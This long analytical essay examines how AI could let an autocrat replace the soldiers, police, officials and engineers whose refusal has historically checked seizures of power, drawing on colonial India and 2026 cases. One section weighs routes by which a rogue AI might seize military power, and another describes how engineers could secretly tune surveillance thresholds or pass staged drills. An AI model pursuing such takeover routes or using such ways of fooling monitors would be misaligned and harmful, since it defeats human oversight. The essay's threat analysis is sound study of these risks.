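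The immediate trigger for the mutiny was a rumour that new rifle cartridges carried cow and pig fat, which would have offended both Hindus and Muslims. Many historians see the mutiny chiefly as a defence of religion. David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, argues instead that the main causes were low pay, poor career prospects and worsening relations with British officers, and that the organisers used the cartridges as a pretext. He thinks most of the active mutineers hoped that a restored Indian ruler would hire them on better terms. If he is right, they rebelled partly because they saw a chance of working for someone else.

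Regiments at Meerut mutinied on 10 May and reached Delhi the next day, where the elderly Mughal emperor became the figurehead of the revolt. David lists more than 30 places where regiments or parts of regiments mutinied between 30 May and 14 June. Nearly the whole Bengal Army eventually revolted, and Britain lost control of much of northern India for months. The reserve force could put down a single mutiny, as it had at Barrackpore in 1824, but not dozens at once.

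British commanders kept control where they disarmed Indian troops before they could mutiny. At Lahore, they used one British infantry regiment and some artillery to disarm four Indian regiments on 13 May 1857, three days after the mutiny began at Meerut.

Britain recovered partly because its other intermediaries and enforcers did not join the revolt. Most of the princes stayed loyal or neutral. The Madras and Bombay armies did too, with few exceptions, and the Punjab Frontier Force helped put down the rebellion. The Imperial Gazetteer of India suggests that these forces stayed loyal in good part because they disliked the Bengal Army. Sikhs fought for Britain even though it had defeated their own army only eight years earlier. Britain also shipped in tens of thousands of soldiers from abroad.

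Fear of being discarded had helped cause the rebellion. In the years before it, the Company had annexed several princely states whose rulers died without a natural heir, and in 1856 it deposed the king of Oudh, where many of the sepoys came from. The widow of the last ruler of Jhansi, one of the annexed states, became a rebel leader.

### How Britain changed the army afterwards

In 1859 a royal commission recommended that Britain keep 80,000 European troops in India, 50,000 of them in Bengal (The Spectator, May 1859). According to Hansard (1930), the new ratio for infantry and cavalry was one British soldier to two Indians in the Bengal Army and one to three in the Madras and Bombay armies. Britain never reached 80,000, but the British share of the army in India rose from about a ninth in 1857 to roughly a third by 1908.

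The government also took most of the artillery away from Indian troops. According to *Post Mutiny Changes*, it kept only 8,000 of the Bengal Army's 120,000 sepoys. It recruited more soldiers from the Punjab and Nepal and mixed soldiers of different backgrounds so that a grievance in one community would be less likely to spread through the army.

The government combined division and force with concessions. David stresses that it rewarded soldiers better and listened to their complaints, and the Indian Army showed little sign of serious disaffection until the Second World War. Britain also stopped annexing princely states. The princes had reason to believe this would last, because loyal princes had shown in 1857 how useful they could be.

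The British rulers of India could not take the loyalty of their European reserve for granted. British officers in Madras mutinied over their pay and appointments in 1809. When the Crown took over from the East India Company after the 1857 rebellion, it gave the Company's European soldiers some of their old privileges to head off another mutiny.

### Intermediaries who bargain or become dispensable

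Most intermediaries never revolted, but they gained a lot from rulers who depended on them. French governors in West Africa tolerated slavery, and even slave trading, because they needed the consent of African elites. In the Gold Coast of the 1930s, chiefs organised boycotts in which farmers withheld their cocoa from European buyers. Colonial governments that tried to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land usually failed because they had accepted customary law, which, Richens notes, then bound them too. One official in the Gold Coast complained that people were manufacturing new traditions on the scale of "a rural industry".

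Rulers have a reason to replace intermediaries when they can. Under the encomienda, Spain gave its conquerors in sixteenth-century Mexico the right to take taxes and labour from local people. Garfias and Sellars (2017) describe it as a way to establish control of territory quickly. In 1542 the Crown ordered that these grants end when their holders died. Grant-holders in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy, and officials in Mexico suspended the order before the same could happen there. The Crown soon allowed the grants to be inherited.

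The Spanish Crown later took direct control of much of Mexico, as epidemics killed most of the indigenous population. Garfias and Sellars argue that the rapid fall in population made this change safer because a general rebellion became less likely and local elites had less to lose, with fewer people left to tax and put to work. By analogy, if machines made human labour less valuable, people who owed their position to controlling workers might also have less to fight for.

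Armed groups in eastern Congo have gone through a similar change much faster. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* finds that they rely more on village chiefs where the chiefs have more power over the villagers than the groups do. The chiefs collect taxes for a group and help make it legitimate. This help makes the chiefs less necessary, and over time the group takes over tax collection and the administration of justice.

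The effect of popular unrest on a shift to direct rule is harder to predict. Some theories hold that rulers take direct control when mass resistance is very likely, and others that they do so when it is very unlikely. Broman (2023), in *Indirect rule and mass threat*, uses a formal model to argue that there are two separate paths to direct rule. Protests against an AI autocrat could thus lead him to keep his intermediaries longer or to replace them sooner.

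### Using intermediaries on the way to rule by machine

While an AI autocrat still needs human cooperation, he could offer to let the heads of the police, the provinces and the largest companies keep their posts, with some extra privileges, and leave them to manage their own staff. He would have to win over far fewer people himself, although just as many would have to keep working. This method might suit a modern state well. If Gerring and colleagues are right that centralised institutions make indirect rule more likely, someone who captures a country with strong ministries has a strong reason to keep them running.

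Machines would at first be most useful to an AI autocrat as a reserve force. They would only need to defeat the few units that rebelled, not patrol every street, and they would not mutiny over allowances. Colonial governments also tried to separate enforcers from the population. *Colonial policing* describes a classic model in which white officers commanded men who lived in barracks apart from the local community. Machines would carry this separation much further because they have no relatives among the people they police.

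Other parts of the analogy are weaker. The British in India were few, but they came from a rich country that could send an army to help them. A domestic autocrat who lost control of half his forces would have no reinforcements unless a foreign government or supplier of AI chose to help him. Colonial governments could also be small because they did little beyond keeping order and collecting modest taxes. An autocrat who wanted to keep a modern economy running would need far more specialists, at least until machines could replace them.

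Modern officials also differ from many chiefs and princes in that their authority comes from the law. A chief whose family had ruled for generations could keep his followers whoever governed the colony. A police commissioner's officers obey him because he was lawfully appointed, so some may stop if he joins an illegal seizure of power. This is a smaller problem in an executive coup, because the president's appointments still look lawful.

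The most important difference is the prospect of replacement. After 1857 Britain had no substitute for the princes and could not expect to find one soon, so its promises to them were fairly believable. An autocrat openly building machines to run the provinces could not reassure his governors in the same way. They might demand payment in advance, secretly keep control of some armed men, or rebel early, as the grant-holders did in Peru.

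An official needed mainly for his local knowledge would lose his leverage long before a governor whom the population trusted. The armed groups in Congo needed chiefs because the groups lacked both local knowledge and legitimacy. AI could probably supply the knowledge quite early, by reading records and monitoring communications, but it would not make people accept a usurper.

A ruler who replaced the intermediaries with AI systems would not have to bribe the systems with land or office. Unlike a prince, a system that ran a province's police would have no revenue, relatives or armed followers. It would have an independent base only if it pursued its own aims or if someone else controlled it, such as the company that trained it or an official who could change its instructions. Britain could isolate a prince because he controlled only one territory. Whoever controlled a system used in every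 province could be more dangerous to the ruler than any prince, because they could withdraw it everywhere at once. The ruler could guard against this by using several unrelated systems, but would then have to bargain with several people.

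## What soldiers and police are still needed for in 2026

Britain relied on about a million people in India to guard roads, patrol villages and make arrests. Machines could do some of that work in 2026. Armies and police forces have automated much of the search for people, but they still need humans for most of what happens after they find someone.

### Finding people and choosing targets

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin held a one-man protest on the Moscow metro. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), the metro's surveillance system identified him, and he later won a case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights. Even with the cameras, police officers had to stop him at a station and take him away.

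Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, but much worse at picking out future dissidents from a whole population, because there are so few of them. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and classifies 99% of each group correctly. It will flag about ten threats and 10,000 innocent people. If four officers can bring in three people a day (an invented figure), the police will need about 13,300 officer-days to question everyone flagged, and will spend nearly all of that time on innocent people.

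Their claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic seems too strong. A system that was right 99.99% of the time would flag about 110 people, and bringing them in would take fewer than 150 officer-days. Anastasopoulos and Lian's better argument is that people adapt, for example by leaving their phones at home, and that local officials distort the data to please their superiors. Still, better detection could greatly reduce the number of enforcers a ruler needs, even if humans still made every arrest. He could then fill the posts from a small, willing minority, as the Argentine army did with its intelligence battalion.

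So far, though, some of the heaviest users of surveillance have also hired many more police. In Xinjiang in western China, a police platform that pools data on residents flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017, according to a leaked official bulletin. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. Around that time, the regional government advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in about a year. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) describes Chinese police forces handing tasks to AI while officers watch screens in command centres.

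Armies have also automated part of the choice of targets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes contractors' software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains" (the steps from spotting a target to striking it) to soldiers. A person usually approves the strike, but may do so with little scrutiny. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, users of Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, could act on its results without significant human review. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each name, though the army disputed the magazine's account. An officer who reviews a name that quickly can still refuse to approve the strike, but is unlikely to notice a reason to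 refuse.

### Flying, driving and fighting

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. President Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. An ordinary front-line crew often has more people than drones in the air, because someone has to navigate and someone has to prepare the batteries and explosives. Software can steer some drones over the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the link, but a person has usually already picked the target.

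Exercises and demonstrations produce much higher ratios. In a US military research exercise in November 2021, one operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that a single soldier could control more than 200. These figures apply when nobody is jamming the signal or shooting back, and they exclude the people who launch and repair the machines. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a shift to large networked swarms would probably happen "over the next several decades".

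Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, wrote in October 2026 that people still pilot most of the "AI-enabled" drones in service. The drones run on narrow software rather than general-purpose models. Someone has to switch on a small drone by hand before it flies, and crews load larger attack drones onto catapults.

Ukrainian units have assaulted Russian positions without infantry, though people steered the drones and ground robots from a distance. In December 2024 a brigade attacked positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, using only these machines. In July 2025 another unit used flying drones and explosive ground robots against a position until the soldiers inside surrendered. A drone then led them to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them prisoner.

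Machines can guard a position too. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps reported that a robot with a machine gun had held one for 45 days in 2025. People operated it remotely, and serviced and reloaded it about every two days. Robots also carry ammunition to the front and bring back wounded soldiers. This saves lives on the most dangerous stretch of road, but people still do most of the supply work. A drone's support staff can also far outnumber its pilots. In 2011 the US Air Force said it needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours.

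If the machines were already fuelled and armed, a ruler could do without most of those 168 people for one night, but not for a month.

### Arrests and crowds

Machines have changed arrest less than any other task. An officer has to get through a door, identify the right person, and restrain someone who is struggling without killing him. Police mostly use robots to see around corners, handle bombs or carry cameras. When Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot in 2016, officers attached the explosive and drove the robot to him remotely.

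Machines can scatter a crowd more easily than they can detain anyone in it. In 2022 Israel installed remote-controlled turrets at two places in the West Bank. The turrets could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helped track targets, and soldiers decided when to fire. With turrets like these, a few people can do work that once needed a line of police, and they don't have to face the crowd.

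Governments can sometimes coerce people without arresting them. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, Chinese officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the case to show how such abuse destroys trust in a system, but it also shows that an official can confine people by changing a database entry. Staff still had to check the codes and enforce quarantine, though automatic gates and payment systems would reduce the number needed.

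A ruler can also make people turn themselves in. The Russian soldiers who followed a drone into captivity did so because they expected to die otherwise. Police in many countries telephone a critic and tell him to come to the station. This works while people believe that officers will fetch them if they stay at home, so a small arresting force can back many threats. As with Britain's reserve in India, the method fails if too many people refuse at once.

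### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The US Defense Department plans to put its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each of the services would also set up a component command.

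American services such as the Army and Navy recruit, train and equip people, and combatant commands use them in operations. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so it could do some of both. He said it would both buy and use machines, and let soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs adapt them together.

Vincent (2026) obtained the 30 November memo that set the timetable and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The two officials in charge, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want to consult Congress on the new powers by 31 December and send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Setting it up requires legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress did not act, the defense secretary could "delegate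 available authorities as necessary". That would make it harder for Congress to attach rules to the force before it exists, although Congress would still control the money.

The plan still relies heavily on people. Under the memo, the services must create career fields for robotics, and Hegseth spoke of career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters". So the command would employ operators and technicians who could refuse an order, though probably fewer of them for a given amount of firepower.

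It matters for the window mainly because, if one headquarters bought, staffed and ran a large part of the drone force, a president would need the cooperation of fewer senior officers to use that force. A new organisation also has no old loyalties, unlike the artillery that Mahmud II had to win over, and a president gets to nominate its first leader. None of this is evidence that anyone intends these effects.

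### Why finding opponents is not enough

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that "seeing is not enforcing". AI has given autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but they still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. The title compares this to the last mile of a delivery, from the depot to the customer's door, which is often the most labour-intensive part. Lian predicts that the costs to autocrats will rise in unexpected ways.

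Soldiers can fail a ruler by shirking, disobeying or defecting. The South Korean field officers who moved slowly in December 2024 were shirking, at least in part. Xu Qinxian disobeyed when he refused to lead his army into Beijing. A soldier who defects joins the other side. In all three cases, the ruler's problem is getting soldiers to act against his opponents, not finding out where those opponents are.

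In August 2024, Bangladesh's generals decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the next day. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, credit young protesters with smartphones for driving her out, but the army's decision also mattered. Better facial recognition would not have helped her, because she still needed soldiers willing to enforce the curfew.

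Iran's regime had enforcers who were willing to shoot, including foreign Shia militias, but its technology helped it much less. It had installed AI street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women kept defying the code and that the cameras could not prevent the mass protests of January 2026.

The best reply to Lian is that a ruler can use the surveillance to watch his own enforcers. Steven Feldstein argued in 2019 that AI helps autocrats solve "principal-agent loyalty problems", which arise when a superior cannot see what a subordinate with his own aims is doing. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes how an AI system could detect a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic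 Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats will use such tools to root out officials who stall, leak or refuse to cooperate.

Monitoring would probably work best against shirking, which depends on superiors being unable to tell caution from disobedience. With a live feed from every officer's camera and vehicle, a commander in Seoul could have seen at once which units were dawdling. Monitoring could also stop officers from sounding each other out before a seizure of power, leaving each unsure what the others would do.

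A ruler can use monitoring to detect soldiers who refuse orders, but he still needs people to arrest or replace them. If one sergeant refuses, the system reports him and others arrest him. If a whole battalion refuses, the ruler learns about it sooner but still has to find another battalion. He can cut off soldiers' pay and lock them out of their weapons' software without sending anyone, which might be enough against a few waverers but would not put other troops on the street in their place.

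### How hard it would be to seize power with machines

Steckler thinks a rogue AI trying to seize power would have to take over a military's weapons, build its own, or persuade the military not to fight. He grants that any single obstacle could be overcome, but argues that the worst scenarios are improbable because they would require so many unlikely events to coincide.

The first obstacle Steckler identifies is that the US military is unlikely to hand over enough control. It has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of its equipment, which they keep physically secured and off the internet. As a company commander, he was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. He adds that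 armed forces change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department's nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

Some of these obstacles hardly matter for a human group. Locked gates and the lack of an internet connection don't stop a president whose officers hold the keys. He can also order troops to stand down, and most of the two million would be far from the capital.

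The slow pace of change would also hinder humans trying to seize power. A president who wanted to replace helicopter crews with machines would face the same contracts, budgets and rival services as any other reformer. Until he finished, he would still need crews who could refuse to fly. So for human groups, Steckler's evidence better supports the claim that they will need other people's cooperation for a long time than the claim that a seizure of power would fail.

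There are two good replies on speed. First, his examples of slow change come largely from a country that was not fighting for its survival. Ukraine was, and it made drones central to its army within about three years of the Russian invasion. Second, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom Steckler quotes, thinks governments and militaries may come to depend fully on AI systems as they hand over more work. That could happen before anyone replaces the old equipment. If officers relied on AI for intelligence, planning and orders, a human crew might still fly the helicopter but would have only the information the software gave them.

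His point about compounding improbabilities is also weaker than it looks. Only one of the three approaches he lists has to succeed, and a leader can combine them. The steps within each approach are also not independent. A leader who has already won control of the drone force is more likely to get the rules and the commander he wants for it.

### Taking a capital and controlling a population

Which tasks matter most depends on whether the group is trying to take power or keep it. The table is a judgement based on the cases and systems above.

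| Task | Taking a capital | Controlling a population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Useful for finding ministers and lawmakers | Needed daily, already highly automated |
| Air and drone strikes | Could deter loyal units, mostly with human pilots | Too destructive for daily use |
| Entering and searching buildings | Essential, still mostly human | Needed often, still mostly human |
| Arrest | A few dozen people | Thousands of people, still human |
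| Crowd control | Could decide the first night, partly automated | Needed during unrest |
| Guarding | A few sites, partly automated | Thousands of sites, mostly human |
| Repair and supply | Can wait a few days | Needed constantly, mostly human |

A group trying to take a capital mainly needs people who will enter buildings and detain a small number of leaders. Drones could not have replaced the specialists who held back in Seoul and Moscow, but a visible threat from the air might have discouraged the crowds and the undecided units. Controlling a population for years requires arrests, guarding and maintenance, and people still do nearly all of that work in 2026.

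Most of the impressive evidence of what machines can do comes from the battlefield, where the aim is usually to kill the enemy or keep him out of an area. Civilians have often left, and an army can tolerate a robot destroying the wrong house. Police work among civilians. They have to question people, keep shops open and work out whether an absent worker is on strike or ill. A ruler also can't end a strike at a power station by bombing it, because he needs the electricity. So an assault without infantry near Lyptsi is weak evidence that machines could police Kharkiv.

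Machines may also look less capable on the battlefield than they would be at home. Russian soldiers have jammers, artillery and drones, while a crowd in a capital city has almost none of these. A machine that survives for a day at the front might patrol an unarmed city for months. A ruler willing to kill as many people as Iran's did would also not need machines that are good at arresting people.

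## What officials are still needed for in 2026

Soldiers and police rely on officials to pay them, pass on their orders, sign warrants and keep the records that show where people live. Most civil servants do work that a plotter doesn't need, such as processing planning applications, and could stay at home for weeks without hindering a seizure of power. The officials in this table are harder to do without.

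| Official | Could refuse by | Could delay by | Could leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paymaster | Withholding pay from units that act unlawfully | Querying the authorisation | Payments to units that should not exist |
| Budget official | Not releasing money for a new force | Asking for a legal review | Plans for the force |
| Election official | Certifying only the true result | Asking for more records | Requests to change the totals |
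| Judge | Not signing a warrant | Asking for more evidence | The names of the targets |
| Database manager | Denying access to records | Insisting on a written request | Whom the group is searching for |
| Aide or duty officer | Not passing on an order | Asking for confirmation | The order, before it takes effect |

An aide who delays an order can affect a coup within minutes, but a paymaster has no leverage over soldiers until the next payday. Most of the table is therefore irrelevant to a military coup that is over in two days. It matters much more in an executive coup, where a president needs money and signatures for months and wants everything to look lawful.

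Sometimes one official's refusal to cooperate is enough. Michigan's board of state canvassers has two members from each party and needs three votes to certify an election. In November 2020, its two Republicans came under pressure not to certify Joe Biden's win. One abstained, but the other, Aaron Van Langevelde, joined the Democrats and cast the third vote to certify. He did his job as usual, and in doing so refused to help overturn the result. His party did not nominate him again. During South Korea's martial law in 2024, finance minister Choi Sang-mok received a note telling him to find money for an emergency legislature. He said he ignored it.

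In January 2025, David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the US Treasury, resisted giving Elon Musk's cost-cutting team access to the system that makes most federal payments. The department put him on leave, he retired, and the team soon had access. The case shows how little one official can do when somebody else can authorise what that official refuses, although nobody was seizing the state by force.

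Ordinary software has already weakened some officials' power to obstruct. In 1920, when German officials refused to work for Kapp, the central bank could deny him money by not handing it over. A modern army is paid automatically, so an official who wants to stop the payments has to intervene, which is more conspicuous than doing nothing and easier to reverse.

### Plans to replace officials

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, has the most ambitious plan to automate a government. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he promised "autonomous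 execution and decision-making" and said the government would assess ministers on how quickly they adopted agentic AI.

Automating half of the services does not mean replacing half of the staff, still less half of the people who could obstruct a ruler. A ministry could automate 50 kinds of licence renewal and leave untouched the one office that approves arrests. The first services on the list are for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

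Deployment has been modest so far. In May 2026 the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was running about 140 AI assistants (Aletihad, 2026). One of the government's first agents manages IT support, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services*. The ministry plans to convert 75% of its own work to agentic AI (TradeArabia, *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*). But as of September, the project's first phase had consisted of training, surveying tasks and setting priorities, and TAG 91.1's *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project* places the use of agents in the second phase. The cabinet approved a full strategy only in late November. The platform on which the agents will run has been joined by 17 companies and other partners (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*).

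The government's April and May announcements include no figure for job cuts. The government has promised to train 80,000 federal employees, about the whole federal workforce. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge, says AI does not replace people. He would have reason to say so even if he expected job losses, but nothing yet suggests that AI agents have replaced many officials.

In December 2026 the UAE also issued a decree-law that bars AI systems from exercising discretionary powers that belong to federal bodies, though they may analyse and recommend, according to Al Amir, in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. Officials' discretion is the right thing to protect, because an official without it cannot lawfully refuse. But the law also lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions without amending each statute, and it requires human oversight only in proportion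 to the risk. The cabinet, whose members would gain most from obedient machines, will write the detailed rules and so decide how strict the law is.

Human oversight can also be a formality. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems used for surveillance, policing or war in six countries, including the United States, the Netherlands and China. They found that weak compliance by users could nullify the oversight. An official who approves whatever the system recommends poses little threat to a ruler, even though she still holds her post.

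Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) list automating discretionary decisions as one way advanced AI could push a society towards a state too strong for it to control. Anastasopoulos, in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, adds that algorithms govern through statistical regularities and can mishandle atypical cases. A clerk who received a highly unusual request, such as one to freeze the bank accounts of 40 legislators, might ask why, but a system that only checks whether the form is complete would process it.

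Russia has stated its intentions but has no comparable plan. In April 2025 its digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, told a Moscow forum that AI could "definitely" replace half of the country's officials, and in some cases more, according to www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence can reduce the number of officials in Russia by 50%* (2025). He made an exception for doctors and teachers. In June 2026 deputy prime minister Tatyana Golikova gave a much lower estimate for the whole labour market, saying that Russia would need 10% fewer workers if it realised 30% of the potential of AI and other new technologies (www1.ru (2026)). Both figures are projections, not counts of posts already cut. Golikova had earlier pointed to a severe labour shortage, which is an ordinary reason to automate.

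Russian state media has already replaced some presenters with AI. Margarita Simonyan, head of the broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist. Gunitsky quotes her on two advantages, that they need no salary and that "the police won't search their homes". They also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did on another state channel in 2022. Coup plotters have usually needed a person to read their announcement, but they could now use an AI presenter instead.

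Other governments use AI widely without giving it officials' powers. The US government listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, half of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Kazakhstan has ruled out AI deputy ministers for now (*Kazakh Government Rules Out AI Deputy Ministers*, The Times of Central Asia, 2026). The US government lost hundreds of thousands of civilian employees in 2025 through resignations, retirements and dismissals, before AI could do most of their work. A government can cut officials before AI is able to replace them if it accepts that some work will go undone.

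### Watching officials more closely

A ruler may not need to replace officials he can watch closely enough. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot perfectly observe their preferences or behaviour. Governments now collect more data on their staff, and AI tools make officials easier to observe by combining records that were kept in separate systems.

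A leader can detect stalling from data on behaviour, such as how long a file stayed on an official's desk, but only after it has begun. With data on her preferences, such as her political donations, he could transfer her before he asks for anything unlawful. Her colleagues would then never see her refuse, so they would have no example to follow.

False positives make it wasteful to screen a whole population for dissidents, but they are less of a problem for a ruler who screens his own staff. Suppose that 500 of a ministry's 10,000 officials would obstruct him, and that a system correctly classifies 90% of the obstructers and 90% of the others. It flags 450 obstructers and 950 others. About two thirds of the accusations are false, but he can transfer all 1,400 people without arresting anyone, leaving only 50 obstructers in the ministry.

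He would still lose many competent people and frighten the rest. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing between tightening such systems and abruptly loosening them, because a strict threshold causes a backlash and a lax one misses real threats.

China has tried watching officials in this way. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies built an anti-corruption system called Zero Trust, which could search more than 150 protected databases. It looked for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings or a friend's bid for a government contract, calculated the likelihood of corruption, and alerted the authorities when that likelihood passed a set level. It could also check satellite images to see whether a village had received the road the government had paid for.

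China's anti-corruption AI system, Zero Trust, had caught 8,721 government employees since 2012, according to Chen (2019), in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The system ran in 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area, and the number it caught was about 0.6% of the more than 1.4 million party members and government employees China disciplined over roughly the same period. The comparison is crude because these places were mostly poor and remote, but it gives no sign that Zero Trust caught unusually many people. The figures therefore don't support Gunitsky's view that the system probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate.

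The trial still met resistance, although a researcher said it avoided politically important places so as not to provoke officials on a large scale. Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county switched the system off. In Xiushui county, a disciplinary official said that nobody had been willing to provide the data, though "they usually comply with a bit of pressure". Other officials objected that no law authorised a computer to search sensitive databases. The researchers saw little or no hope of a national rollout. Most of this comes from people inside the project, many of them unnamed, and the local governments did not respond to questions, so the governments' motives are partly guesswork.

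The retreat did not end AI monitoring of Chinese officials. In January 2025, investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets after AI flagged several public tenders (The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*). *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes a broader campaign that uses tools such as the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. The officials in a few counties who got rid of one system could not stop the central leadership from trying again.

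Data that a government collects to measure its performance could also show which offices are stalling. The UAE, for example, tracks more than 150 million data points a month on how its government performs, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*.

### Which route narrows the window sooner

Monitoring could weaken officials' ability to obstruct an autocrat years before AI replaces them, because software can record that an official is stalling before it can do her job. As with soldiers, monitoring works mainly against quiet refusal. An official who can no longer deliberately lose a file or stall by waiting for clarification has to comply or refuse openly.

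However, monitoring cannot replace an official's signature. If three of Michigan's four canvassers had refused to sign a false result, a president with perfect information would still have had no certificate. He would have needed to replace them with people who would sign. A patient leader might find it easier to fill the few hundred most important posts with loyal people than to automate them, and monitoring would help him choose whom to remove. Automation becomes more useful when he needs thousands of willing officials, for example to run a tax system that the existing staff have abandoned.

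The Chinese case gives some reason to think officials can resist being watched. They can do it early, while the full human staff is still in place, and they don't need to recognise a coup in advance. Corrupt officials have as much reason to object as principled ones. Zero Trust also depended on disciplinary officials, who spent many hours labelling data for it and had to check its alerts.

But the local governments in those counties could switch off the system that was monitoring them, and most civil servants could not do that to a system run by a head of state. Officials who fight an anti-corruption system also look guilty, which makes it hard for them to win public support. And a superior who lets a corrupt official keep his job can threaten to punish him later, so even a system that sends few people to prison could make many officials afraid to refuse an order.

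Nagawa proposes updating the laws that protect officials' autonomy. The objection in Xiushui, that no law let a computer search those databases, suggests that legal limits can give officials grounds to resist even in a one-party state. A legislature could, for instance, require a court's approval before anyone combined officials' personal records, though this rule would also protect some officials who were taking bribes.

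## Engineers and AI companies as people who could refuse

A ruler who replaced his paymasters, censors and police analysts with software would still need people to keep it running. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 2026 that AI systems need a small staff of engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them, and that this work is too technical for a ruler to judge. In their view, a ruler who automates the work of thousands of unreliable subordinates comes to depend on a few people he understands even less. They call these people digital praetorians, after the Roman imperial guard, which began by protecting emperors and later auctioned the throne.

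### What the engineers could withhold or distort

Engineers could stop work, but Gunitsky and Schneier put more weight on quieter methods. The people who maintain a surveillance system decide which warnings reach the ruler, whom the system flags and what the censors suppress. When Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries drove towards Moscow in June 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler in his position would rely on dashboards and sorted intercepts. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours.

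Such tampering could be hard to spot. In an invented example, a system scores everyone in a city from 0 to 100 and reports the 1,000 people who score above 80. If an engineer raises the threshold to 90, the list might shrink to 200 names, and conspirators who scored 85 would drop off it. The ruler might conclude from the shorter list that the city had become calmer. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to keep adjusting such thresholds anyway, so one more change might not look suspicious.

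The comparison with the praetorians makes engineers sound more powerful than they are. The Roman guards were armed and stood next to the emperor. Engineers have passwords, but armed people can arrest them. Around 1940 the Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed a bomber while imprisoned by the secret police. Stalin could judge the work by whether the aircraft flew, even though he couldn't check the aerodynamics.

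A ruler's ignorance matters most where he can't test the engineers' work. He finds out every month whether the tax system works, but he can't find out whether an alert system would report a coup by his security chief until somebody attempts one. He could stage fake plots as drills, but engineers who recognised a drill could make sure the system passed. He could also have a second team or another AI system review the work, but he would then have to trust that team or whoever built that system.

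Even successful digital praetorians might do the population little good. Rome's Praetorian Guard replaced emperors but left the empire in place. Similarly, if an engineer helps a rival depose a ruler by cutting off the ruler's information, the rival takes over the same AI systems.

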